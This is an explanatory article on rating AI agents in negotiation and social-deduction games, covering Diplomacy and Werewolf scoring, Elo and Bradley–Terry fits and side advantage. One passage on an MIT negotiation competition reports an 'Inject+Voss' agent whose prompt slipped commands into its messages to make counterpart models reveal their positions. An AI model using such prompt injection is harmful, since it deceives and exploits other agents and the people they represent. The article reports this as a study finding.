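# Rating AI agents in multiplayer negotiation and social-deduction games

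## The games, and what a rating is

Developers and researchers often measure AI agents by making them play games against each other and turning the results into ratings, much as chess federations rate human players. An agent here is the whole program that plays the game, usually a large language model together with its prompt and any tools it can call. Chess and Go served this purpose for decades, and newer tournaments add games in which the players talk, bargain, form alliances and lie.

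Two tournaments from 2026 illustrate the range of games used. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) set language models against each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had them negotiate over cases from business-school courses. Both research groups prefer games to a fixed set of test questions for similar reasons. The questions can leak into a model's training data, and strong models end up close to full marks, whereas an opponent gets harder to beat as models improve.

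Chess ratings assume that there are two players, that alternating colours makes their seats equal, and that one player's win is the other's loss. Negotiation and social-deduction games break these assumptions in several ways, as a short round of each illustrates.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer devised in the 1950s, seven players each command one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each centre that a power owns supports one army or fleet, and a power that takes 18 centres wins. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, whose value depends on the scoring system. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that draws are common among experienced players, who often work together to stop anyone from reaching 18.

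Each turn begins with private talks, in which players may promise anything but nobody can enforce a promise. Every player then writes secret orders for all their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a player overcomes resistance by having one unit support another.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three powers. France and Germany each order an army into Burgundy, France from Paris and Germany from Munich. The armies are equally strong, so they bounce and neither gets in. France could have won the province by ordering a second army, in Marseilles, to support the move, which would have made it two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont in the same turn, the attack cuts the support and the armies bounce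 as before. Whether France takes Burgundy can therefore depend on Italy's order, even though Italy isn't trying to enter the province.

Diplomacy players call talk "press." *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) distinguishes the full game, which has private messages, from a public-press variant, in which everyone sees every message, and no-press, in which players send no messages. Even no-press players communicate a little by using their orders as signals.

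### Werewolf

Werewolf sets an informed minority against an uninformed majority. In the eight-player version common in research, two players are Werewolves and know each other. The other six are a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers, and each knows only their own role. At night the Werewolves pick a victim, the Doctor picks someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. By day the survivors hear who has died, argue, and vote on whom to exile. The village wins once it has exiled both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they are as numerous as the other surviving players.

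*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) follows one such debate between language models. The Seer, playing under the name Ginger, announced that Derek was a Werewolf. Some players believed her, but others suspected her, since a Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer. Derek responded by claiming a role he didn't have and making an accusation of his own. That turned one undecided Villager against him, but the Doctor kept suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, defended her. Bailis and colleagues could trace these shifts because they held a non-binding vote after every utterance.

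Communication strongly affects who wins Werewolf. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 simplified games in which nobody exchanged information, and the village won 1.2% of them. When the simulated Seer announced every Werewolf it found and the Villagers believed it blindly, the village won every time. Actual games fall in between because the Villagers have to work out whom to believe.

### Bargaining

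Many researchers still use the bargaining game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players split five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points for the full set, and both score zero if they fail to agree. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses the same three kinds of item. For instance, one player gets 2 points per book, 1 per hat and 2 per ball.

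*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) describes a game in which two players divide 10 apples, 10 bananas and 10 crepes. Player A values an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3; player B values them at $3, $2 and $1. If they reach no agreement within six rounds, neither gets anything. If A opens by offering half of everything, each player would get $30 worth of food. If B then proposes that A take all the crepes and B all the apples, with the bananas still split evenly, each would get $40 worth.

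| Division | A's value | B's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| A takes the crepes, B the apples, and they halve the bananas | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| A takes the crepes and the bananas, B the apples | $50 | $30 | $80 |

The trade leaves both players $10 better off than the even split. If A then holds out for the bananas as well, A gains another $10, B loses $10, and the total stays the same. Negotiation teachers call the first move creating value and the second claiming value, and Zhu and colleagues use the same terms. How hard a player can push depends on what it would get without a deal. In this game it would get nothing, but in Zhu and colleagues' cases each side has a private fallback.

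### How these games differ from chess

In chess, the only inequality between the two seats is that White moves first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues balance this by giving each model White in 20 of the 40 games it plays against each opponent. The seven seats in Diplomacy have different neighbours and coastlines, and Russia starts with four units while the others start with three.

In Werewolf the two sides differ in size, knowledge and powers, so one side can win more often even when all the players are equally skilled. This is called a side advantage. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured it by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games. Under the standard rules the village won 73.4% of them, because the Seer could reveal itself at once and the Doctor could then protect it every night, which left the Werewolves little they could do to win. Changing the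 rules on protection, tied votes and speaking order reduced the village's win rate to 56.7%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that a different model would probably produce different percentages. Side advantage can distort ratings, since an agent that played for the village more often than its rivals would seem stronger than it is.

In chess, no teammate or third player affects the result. A Werewolf player wins or loses with teammates it did not choose and often cannot identify. In Diplomacy, another player's orders can change a player's position, as when an Italian order causes a player to lose Burgundy.

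In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is another's loss. In a general-sum game, players can gain or lose together, as A and B did with their crepes and apples. Researchers usually treat Diplomacy as zero-sum across all seven players because only one can win, but two players can still gain together, as when France and Germany both grow at Italy's expense. Werewolf looks zero-sum if one counts only the two sides. It is general-sum if one counts each player, because teammates win together and a village victory produces six winners while a Werewolf victory produces two.

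### Ratings, rankings and payoff tables

A rating is a number given to each agent. Sorting the agents by rating gives a ranking, which shows only their order, so the ratings can't be recovered from it. The pool is the set of agents whose games with each other produce the ratings.

Most rating methods start, explicitly or implicitly, from a payoff table, which lists the average result for every possible combination of agents. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) treats this table as a game in which each player makes one move, choosing an agent. For example, a season of English Premier League football becomes a game in which each player has 20 possible moves, one for each club.

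The table is small for two-player games, since ten agents make only 45 pairings. But ten agents can fill Diplomacy's seven powers in 604,800 ways, even if no agent may take two seats. The whole Game Arena record for Werewolf, by comparison, is 31,472 games. Most of the table will therefore stay empty for games with many players, so a rating method has to fill the gaps with assumptions.

The simplest rating is an agent's average result against every other agent in the pool. It works well when results are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C ("beats" here means "wins more often than not"). Results are intransitive when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

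### Nash equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard intransitive game. Each entry in its payoff table is the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the possible moves. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average score of +1/4 if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every reply averages zero. If both players randomise this way, neither has any reason to change.

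A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one. The idea also applies to Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues point out that players must randomise their orders because opponents could exploit predictable ones.

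An equilibrium of the payoff table is attractive for rating because it suggests how much weight to give each opponent. A plain average treats every agent in the pool as an equally likely opponent. Marris and colleagues object that a real opponent would favour its strongest options, and that the average depends heavily on which agents are in the pool.

Equilibrium is best justified as a solution in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy protects its user against any opponent and it does not matter which equilibrium one picks. Neither is true of games in general. Suppose A and B each name the one division they will accept, and get nothing unless the two match. Both naming the $40–$40 deal is an equilibrium, and so is both naming the $50–$30 deal, because whoever switches alone gets nothing. Someone therefore has to choose between the two equilibria. Players also might never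 reach an equilibrium. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that no process of adjustment meeting a few minimal conditions can be relied on to reach one in every game. Partly for such reasons, some rating methods use correlated equilibrium, a looser condition in which a mediator randomly draws a joint plan and no player gains by disobeying it.

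### What people want from a rating

People use ratings to rank players, predict the next game, and make claims about skill. Zhu and colleagues, for example, interpret the number they estimate for each model as its "latent negotiation skill". A rating that does one of these well may not do the others well, even in a two-player zero-sum game where the players don't talk.

Game Arena's poker results, from ten models available in February 2026, show that a model's rank can be a poor guide to whether it will win its next match. Grok 4 came third by winnings because of large margins in favourable pairings, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin and still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished eighth. Rank is an even poorer guide to general strategic skill. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating in both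 the main chess event and Werewolf, but lost chips at poker, where it folded far too often.

### Three problems for any rating

If agents beat each other in a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, every ranking places some agent above another that beats it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no circles among eight models in their full set of Werewolf games, so it makes sense to check each pool for them rather than assume they exist.

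A player's rating also depends on its opponents. In a pool of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, all three average zero. Adding a second rock player raises paper's average to +1/3 and lowers scissors' to −1/3, although no player has changed its strategy. Something similar happened to the four bots that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017. Against a bot that imitated human dialogue, the most heavily optimised of the four scored highest, averaging 8.3 points out of 10, and the imitator itself scored lowest, with 5.4. Against humans, the two were about level, with 4.6 for the optimised bot and 4.7 for the imitator. The optimised bot still got excellent terms when it reached a deal with people, but it closed only 57.2% of its negotiations with them, compared with 94.4% of those with the imitator.

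The remaining problem is that a single rating can hide differences between abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the top models when Zhu and colleagues had it negotiate against other models over several issues at once. When two copies of it negotiated a job offer with each other, they reached on average 80.0% of the largest possible joint gain, significantly less than the 87.4% reached by pairs of business students. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the model was better at claiming value than at creating it. Whoever designed a single rating for negotiation would have to choose how much weight to give each ability.

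## Turning a finished game into a score

Every rating method takes scores as input, so someone must first decide how to score a finished game. That decision alone can determine how the agents rank. In chess, almost everyone counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, but there is much more choice in how to score Diplomacy, bargaining and Werewolf.

### Diplomacy

A power that wins outright, which players call a solo win, gets the full score and the other six get nothing. The common scoring rules agree on this and differ over draws. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which proposes a version of the game for testing cooperation, describes the two rules in use on webDiplomacy, a popular site for online play. Under draw-size scoring, all the players who are still in the game split the points equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player's share depends on how many centres it holds:

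share of player *i* = (centres of *i*)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres²)

Suppose the players agree to a draw when they hold 10, 9, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 centres. The squares are 100, 81, 64, 16, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 266, so the leader gets 100/266, or about 38%.

| Centres held | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 37.6% | 30.5% | 24.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
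| Draw size | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

The choice between these rules can reverse a ranking. If every game ended on this board, one agent might always finish with 4 centres while another finished with 10 in half its games and none in the rest. Draw-size scoring would rank the first agent higher, with an average of 16.7% against 8.3%, but sum-of-squares scoring would rank the second higher, with 18.8% against 6.0%. If only solo wins counted, both would score zero.

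The scoring rules also reward different play. If the leader takes the last centre of the smallest power just before the draw, draw-size scoring raises each of the five remaining players from 16.7% to 20%, so all of them have a reason to help. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the leader rises to 42.3% and everyone else's share falls. An agent trained under one rule may therefore look weak under the other only because it learned to pursue a different goal.

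The main studies of no-press Diplomacy used sum-of-squares scoring, including *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) also used it, and lists *No Press Diplomacy* among the earlier studies that did. The 2020 and 2022 studies made an exception for anonymous games against people, where the human host chose the scoring system. Scores from those games may therefore not be comparable with scores from games between programs.

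Because the shares add up to 100%, seven identical agents average one seventh each, or 14.3%. *DipLLM* (2025) uses this figure as the baseline for equal performance when its agent plays against six copies of another. The comparison is only fair if the agent plays each of the seven powers equally often, since some starting positions are better than others. *DipLLM* also reports how often an agent wins, ends a drawn game with the most centres, survives or is eliminated. These rates help because very different records can produce the same average. An agent that averages 20% might win one game in five and get nothing from the rest, or it might take a fifth of the points in every game.

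Studies score Diplomacy games in different ways. *Richelieu* (2024), which describes a language-model agent, used C-Diplo, a system from human tournaments that awards 37 points to the player with the most centres in a draw. Diplomacy scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the board and movement rules are identical.

*Welfare Diplomacy* raises a deeper objection. Both webDiplomacy rules divide a fixed total, which keeps the game zero-sum, so no agent can earn credit for leaving everybody better off. One alternative is to stop after a fixed number of turns and give each player the square root of its number of centres. A power with 4 centres would then gain 0.24 points by taking one more and lose 0.27 by losing one, so a 50-50 gamble over a centre would lose points on average. The total would also vary. The seven scores on the board above would add up to 13.4,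 while six powers with 5 centres and one with 4 would total 15.4. Players would probably fight less under this rule, so it would test a different skill from the one the no-press studies measured.

### Points and wins in bargaining

The natural score in a bargaining game is the value each player takes away. Scoring the game as a win for whoever took more can give very different results, though it suits most rating methods, which were built for winners and losers.

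Suppose two agents each negotiate with the same sort of opponent over how to split 100 points. The mild agent always reaches a deal and gets 40. The tough agent gets 70 half the time, and the other half it fails to reach a deal and both sides get nothing.

| | Mild agent | Tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, all negotiations | 40 | 35 |
| Average points, completed deals only | 40 | 70 |
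| Opponent's average points | 60 | 15 |
| Both sides' average total | 100 | 50 |
| Match score if the higher scorer wins (draw = ½) | 0% | 75% |

The mild agent gets 40 points in every match and its opponent gets 60. The tough agent wins half of its matches by 70 to 30 and draws the rest at 0–0, so it averages 35 points and its opponent averages 15. Someone who wants the most points should therefore choose the mild agent, which also earns four times as much for its opponent. But a leaderboard based on match results would rank the tough agent far higher, because the mild agent's matches all count as losses.

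A competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference scored a general-sum game as a contest in much this way. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma that *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes, the agents exchange messages, and then each privately chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two. Two agents both score well if they cooperate with each other and badly if they both defect, but an agent that defects against a cooperator scores best, at the cooperator's expense. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent with the most total points, or each agent tied for the most, gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1.

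The effect is easiest to see with the usual textbook payoffs, where agents get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and an agent that exploits another gets 5 while the other gets 0. In a single-round game, the rewards would be as follows.

| What the three agents do | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 6, 6, 6 | +1, +1, +1 |
| All defect | 2, 2, 2 | +1, +1, +1 |
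| One defects against both cooperators | 10, 3, 3 | +1, −1, −1 |
| Two cooperate with each other, and every other choice is to defect | 4, 4, 2 | +1, +1, −1 |

Three agents that cooperate earn three times as many points as three that defect, but they get the same reward. Under this rule, two agents can still benefit from working together to leave the third behind, but making everyone better off earns nothing. An agent can also earn more points but get a lower reward. One that finishes with 3 points gets −1 if another agent has 10, while one with 2 points gets +1 if nobody has more.

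The rule is practical because the competition's other three games already had winners and losers, so one rating method could handle all four. But a high rating in this prisoner's dilemma is evidence that an agent can avoid finishing behind, and only weak evidence that it is good at cooperating.

### A negotiation competition with several scores

Organisers can record several results from a negotiation instead of a single win or loss. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

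Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, how the other side felt about the negotiation afterwards, and how few turns they needed to reach a deal.

The agent that was best at claiming value did not win overall, because the overall ranking also included ratings from its counterparts, who placed it in the bottom 4% of the field. Its prompt, "Inject+Voss", told it to slip commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then proposed terms worse than those it had revealed, the Inject+Voss agent would ask how it was supposed to accept them, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

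The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before making an offer. Its prompt made it set out its goals, its price limits and its counterpart's likely priorities, and included safeguards to stop counterparts from extracting this analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

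A competition scored only on value claimed would therefore have had a different winner. It would also have rewarded a skill that few people mean by negotiation, since Inject+Voss depended on tricking other language models and might do nothing against a human. Counterpart ratings have a different problem, because in this competition they came from other copies of GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller experiment with 259 people, Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the human and AI ratings, which suggests that the AI ratings track human satisfaction, but far from perfectly.

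Counting failed negotiations made a large difference here too, much as it did for the mild and tough agents. About 31% of the negotiations over the tenancy and the job ended without a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning how friendly and understanding it told the agent to be. When failed negotiations were included, a 10-point increase in warmth was associated with about 26 more points for the agent. Among completed deals only, where agents earned roughly 1,800 points, it was associated with about 6 fewer.

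Both results are correct. Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals, but they got slightly worse terms on the deals they closed. Scoring only completed deals would therefore make warmth look harmful. The effect was small, since warmth and dominance (a similar rating of how assertive the prompt was) together explained less than 1% of the variation in points.

An organiser must also choose how to combine scenarios. Agents claimed value in the tens for the chair and usually over a thousand for the tenancy and the job, so the chair would hardly affect a ranking based on the total. Percentiles solve this problem but discard the size of the gaps, so an agent that finished just ahead of its rivals gets the same score as one that finished far ahead.

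### Werewolf and its proxy measures

The simplest score for Werewolf gives 1 to every player on the winning side and 0 to everyone on the losing side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues start from this score in *Game Arena* and compute how often each model wins in each role. The score matches the aim of the game, but it reveals very little about any one player, because a Villager who dies on the first night can still win and a Seer who does everything right can still lose. Researchers therefore need a great many games to tell good players from lucky ones.

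This is why some researchers add proxy measures, which count things that good players seem likely to do. *WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines several. Identification precision is the share of a player's guesses about other players' roles that are correct, and voting success is the share of its votes at critical moments that succeed. The paper also scores special roles on how often they survive and how well they use their powers. For example, a Seer's score is the share of Werewolves it investigated, and a Werewolf's score depends on how many rounds it survives and whether it is alive at the end.

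Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested measures of this kind on all their Werewolf games, and the proxies barely separated the models.

| Proxy | Result in *Game Arena* |
|---|---|
| Survival of key roles, such as the Seer and the Werewolves | About 0.5 for most models |
| Identification precision | About 0.65 for all models |
| Voting success | Close to 1.0 for all models |
| Margin and speed of victory | Almost the same for all models |

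The models did differ in how often they won, so the proxies were missing something. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the flat voting scores to conformity. Capable models tend to settle on a common target during the debate, because a player who votes differently may reveal its role or private knowledge. The vote then mostly reflects the group's decision. A model may even identify a Werewolf but vote for someone else to avoid exposing itself, and a voting measure would count that as a mistake.

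Survival has a different flaw, because sacrificing an important player can be the best move. Suppose the Seer in an eight-player game finds a Werewolf on the first night, while the Werewolves kill a Villager. If the Seer announces its discovery the next day and the village believes it, the village exiles that Werewolf. The other Werewolf may well kill the Seer that night, which would leave five players, only one of them a Werewolf. If the Seer had kept quiet, it might have lived longer, but the village would have voted without its information.

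Scoring players on survival would penalise the Seer for speaking up. It would also penalise models for following the *Game Arena* prompt's instruction to put their team's victory above their own survival. The score needs to match the goal in the prompt. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise told models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise reasonably play it safe or try to be entertaining.

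The proxies varied much more in Xia and colleagues' own experiments, but that variation isn't strong evidence that they measure skill. When ByteDance's Doubao model played the village, its voting success was 0.37 against DeepSeek-V3 and 0.91 against GPT-4o-mini. Its identification precision against the same opponents was 0.46 and 0.89. Both measures seem to depend heavily on how well the opponents lie. Each figure comes from only ten games, so chance could account for some of the difference.

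Proxies are still useful for working out why a model loses, but ranking models by them is harder to justify when the researcher already has the game results.

### Games with three sides

Even a plain win-loss record becomes awkward when a game has more than two sides. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a third faction to Werewolf, a single player called the Jester. The other nine players are two Werewolves, six Villagers and a Doctor, with no Seer. The Jester wins if the other players vote it out, and loses if the Werewolves kill it or it is still alive at the end. When the Jester wins, the village and the Werewolves both lose.

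Mittal ran 60 games in which a single model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B) played all ten seats. The Jester won 55% of the games, the village 37% and the Werewolves 8%. Since each game used only one model, these gaps show that some sides are easier to win with than others. A fair comparison of models would therefore compare one model's results as Jester with another's results as Jester, and do the same for Werewolves.

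The Jester's advantage depends on mistakes by the other players. In 13 of GPT-4.1's 20 games, the Werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day and immediately lost, although their prompt warned them about this. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager in a separate test of GPT-4.1, the village won all 11 games, compared with 35% of similar games with the Jester present. A perfect record in the two-sided game was therefore a poor predictor of the same model's results with a third side.

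Mittal interprets the Jester's win rate as a measure of how badly the other players reason about hidden motives. That seems fair for the Werewolves, who know their partner and can work out that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent Villager. It is less clear that it's fair for the Villagers, who may have lacked the evidence to do better. When another model read the transcripts and tried to name everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about what guessing among four roles would achieve.

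A role's win rate can also change when only another role improves. In half of the runs, Mittal let the model write down lessons after each game for its next turn as the Jester. With these notes, DeepSeek-V3.1's win rate rose from 30% to 70% as the Jester and fell from 60% to 30% as the village, although the village's instructions stayed the same. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten games. Seven wins out of ten are consistent with a true win rate from about 40% to 89%.

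A Jester victory also leaves it unclear how the village and the Werewolves compare, since both lost, even if one was a single vote from winning. A rating method that compares agents two at a time has to count the game as a draw between those two sides or leave the comparison out, and the rules of the game give no reason to prefer either option.

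## Elo ratings when more than two agents play

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess, where each game has two players and one result. Anyone who applies it to Diplomacy or Werewolf first has to decide how to count a result among seven or eight players.

### Two players

Elo turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, which is the average result the formula predicts under the usual chess scoring:

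expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. Only the gap matters, so adding 1,000 to every rating in the pool would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating of 1,500 on one leaderboard cannot be compared with 1,500 on another.

After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

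new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (actual score − expected score)

The organiser picks the constant K, which controls how far one game can move a rating. Suppose A is rated 1,600, B is rated 1,500 and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and B loses 7.2. If A loses, it drops 12.8 points and B gains them. If A wins 64% of these games, its gains and losses cancel out on average, so its rating stays roughly the same.

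### Fitting all the games at once

Elo ratings are updated after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Suppose agents A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each wins ten of their twenty games. A finishes about 130 points below B if all of A's wins come first, and about 130 points above if they all come last. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for human players, since someone who has just won ten games in a row may well have improved, but it makes little sense for programs that didn't change between games.

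The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, avoids this problem. It gives each agent a positive strength and makes the following prediction:

chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

If an agent's strength is 10^(rating ÷ 400), this is the same curve as Elo's expected score. But instead of updating the ratings after each game, a computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the whole record of results most probable. With those ratings, each agent's expected total score over all its games equals its actual total. If A and B play only each other and A wins 15 of 20, A must be three times as strong as B, a lead of 191 points. In the example with ten wins each, the two agents get equal ratings whatever the order of the wins.

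With more agents, the fit has to compromise. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model expects A to beat C 90% of the time, because A should be nine times as strong as C. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, no set of ratings can match all three results. (When the results run in a circle, the ratings cannot even get every winner right.)

A batch fit suits most language-model tournaments because a model with a fixed version and prompt doesn't change between games, so early results are as informative as late ones. The exceptions are agents that take notes between games and models that their providers quietly update, since both change over time. A new entrant can also shift everyone's ratings, because a batch fit recalculates them from the whole record.

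Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their chess games, counting each draw as half a win and setting the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1,325 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview second with 1,297. Pro's 28-point lead over Flash implies that it would score about 54% against Flash, and its 1,325-point lead over DeepSeek implies that DeepSeek would score about one point in 2,000 games against it. Forty games between two models are too few to measure a rate that low, so the estimate relies on results against models rated in between and on the Bradley–Terry curve being right for very uneven matches.

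The fit can rank two groups of agents against each other only if they have played each other, directly or through a chain of shared opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues expect this to become a practical problem as companies withdraw old models, which can then no longer play new ones. An agent that wins every game also causes a problem, because its most probable rating is infinite. The person doing the fit therefore usually adds a prior, a mild starting assumption that pulls extreme ratings towards the average.

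### Cutting a game into pairs

The usual way to apply Elo to a game with more than two players is to treat each pair of players as a two-player match, won by whichever of them scored higher in the full game. A seven-player game of Diplomacy therefore counts as 21 matches.

On the earlier Diplomacy board, the players held 10, 9, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 centres. The leader wins all six of its pairs, the player with 4 centres wins three and loses three, and the eliminated player loses all six. If all seven had equal ratings and K was 20, the leader would gain 60 points from one game and the eliminated player would lose 60. Many organisers would find these swings too large. Dividing K by six brings the largest change back to that of a two-player game.

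Comparing players in pairs also discards the margins between them. In Diplomacy, a leader with ten centres gets the same credit for beating a player with nine as for beating a player with none. In a solo win, the winner wins six pairs and the other 15 count as draws, so a player who held 16 centres when the winner reached 18 gets the same result as one who was eliminated early. In bargaining games, a deal worth $40 to each of two agents counts as a draw, as would a deal worth $30 to each.

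In eight-player Werewolf, 16 of the 28 pairs of players are teammates, who always get the same score. The other 12 pairs each have one Werewolf and one member of the village. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count a pair only when one player scored higher than the other, so their 31,472 games yield up to 377,664 comparisons.

This way of counting gives a Werewolf game more weight than a village game. Each Werewolf appears in six of the 12 pairs, and each village player in only two. An agent that rotates evenly through the eight seats is a Werewolf in a quarter of its games, but those games supply half of its comparisons. Its rating therefore depends disproportionately on how well it plays as a Werewolf, which the organiser may not have intended.

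### One game is one result

When a Werewolf game is split into 12 pairings of opposing players, the same team wins all 12 because they come from a single victory. Treating them as separate matches makes the ratings look much more certain than they are.

Suppose the village wins 60 games out of 100. The 95% margin of error on its win rate is about 10 percentage points either way. Treating the 1,200 pairs of players from these games, 12 per game, as independent matches shrinks the calculated margin to under 3 points. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could move an estimate, is then too small by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12.

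The worst case, a factor of 3.5, applies to estimates of side advantage, because all 12 pairs affect them, and to tournaments in which one model plays every village role and another plays both Werewolves. For an agent that rotates through the seats among a mix of other models, the factor is closer to 2, because only some of the pairs in each game involve that agent.

The simplest fix is to resample whole games, a form of bootstrap. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew 31,472 games at random from their record of 31,472, allowing repeats, and calculated Elo ratings from that sample. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of each model's ratings. Because each game is drawn with all of its pairs, this method doesn't treat pairs from the same game as independent evidence.

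| Model | Elo in Werewolf | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 | 116 to 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | fixed at 0 |

The official leaderboard calculates its ratings differently but ranks the agents in the same order. First place is clear, but second and third are too close to rank confidently, even after more than 30,000 games. GPT-5 mini has no interval because its rating is the fixed reference point for the scale.

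The same reasoning applies whenever results share a cause. In poker, models could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, so one hand could influence later ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore resampled whole 100-hand episodes instead of single hands.

### Side advantage

A side advantage can enter the formula as extra rating points for whoever sits on the stronger side:

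expected score of a village player against a Werewolf = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Werewolf's rating − village player's rating − *h*) ÷ 400))

Here *h* is the village's advantage in Elo points. It is best to estimate *h* and the ratings together, because a high win rate for the village might mean either that the village has an easier task or that better agents played as villagers more often, and only a joint fit can separate the two. For games with more roles or starting positions, one can add a term for each.

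If the same agent plays every seat, the ratings cancel out and *h* can be calculated from the village's win rate alone. The Game Arena balance experiment used this setup. It also covered two sets of rules between the standard and the balanced ones, again with 500 games each. The last two columns below convert the win rates into Elo points.

| Rules | Village win rate | Advantage in Elo points | 95% range |
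|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% | 176 | 143 to 213 |
| Doctor cannot protect itself | 72.4% | 168 | 135 to 203 |
| Also, ties exile nobody and the speaking and voting order is fixed | 60.6% | 75 | 44 to 107 |
| Balanced: also, the order rotates and the Doctor cannot protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% | 47 | 17 to 78 |

These results only partly support the idea that the village had an advantage because the Doctor protected the Seer every night. The biggest drop came when the tie and order rules changed, while the Doctor could still protect the same player every night. Banning repeated protection came with a further drop of 3.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

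Under standard rules, the 176-point advantage is larger than the 151-point gap on the Werewolf table between the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the worst, GPT-5 mini. That gap predicts that Gemini's side will win about 70% of the time when the two are on opposite sides. Knowing which of two players was in the village would therefore have predicted the winner slightly better than knowing which was the best model and which was the worst.

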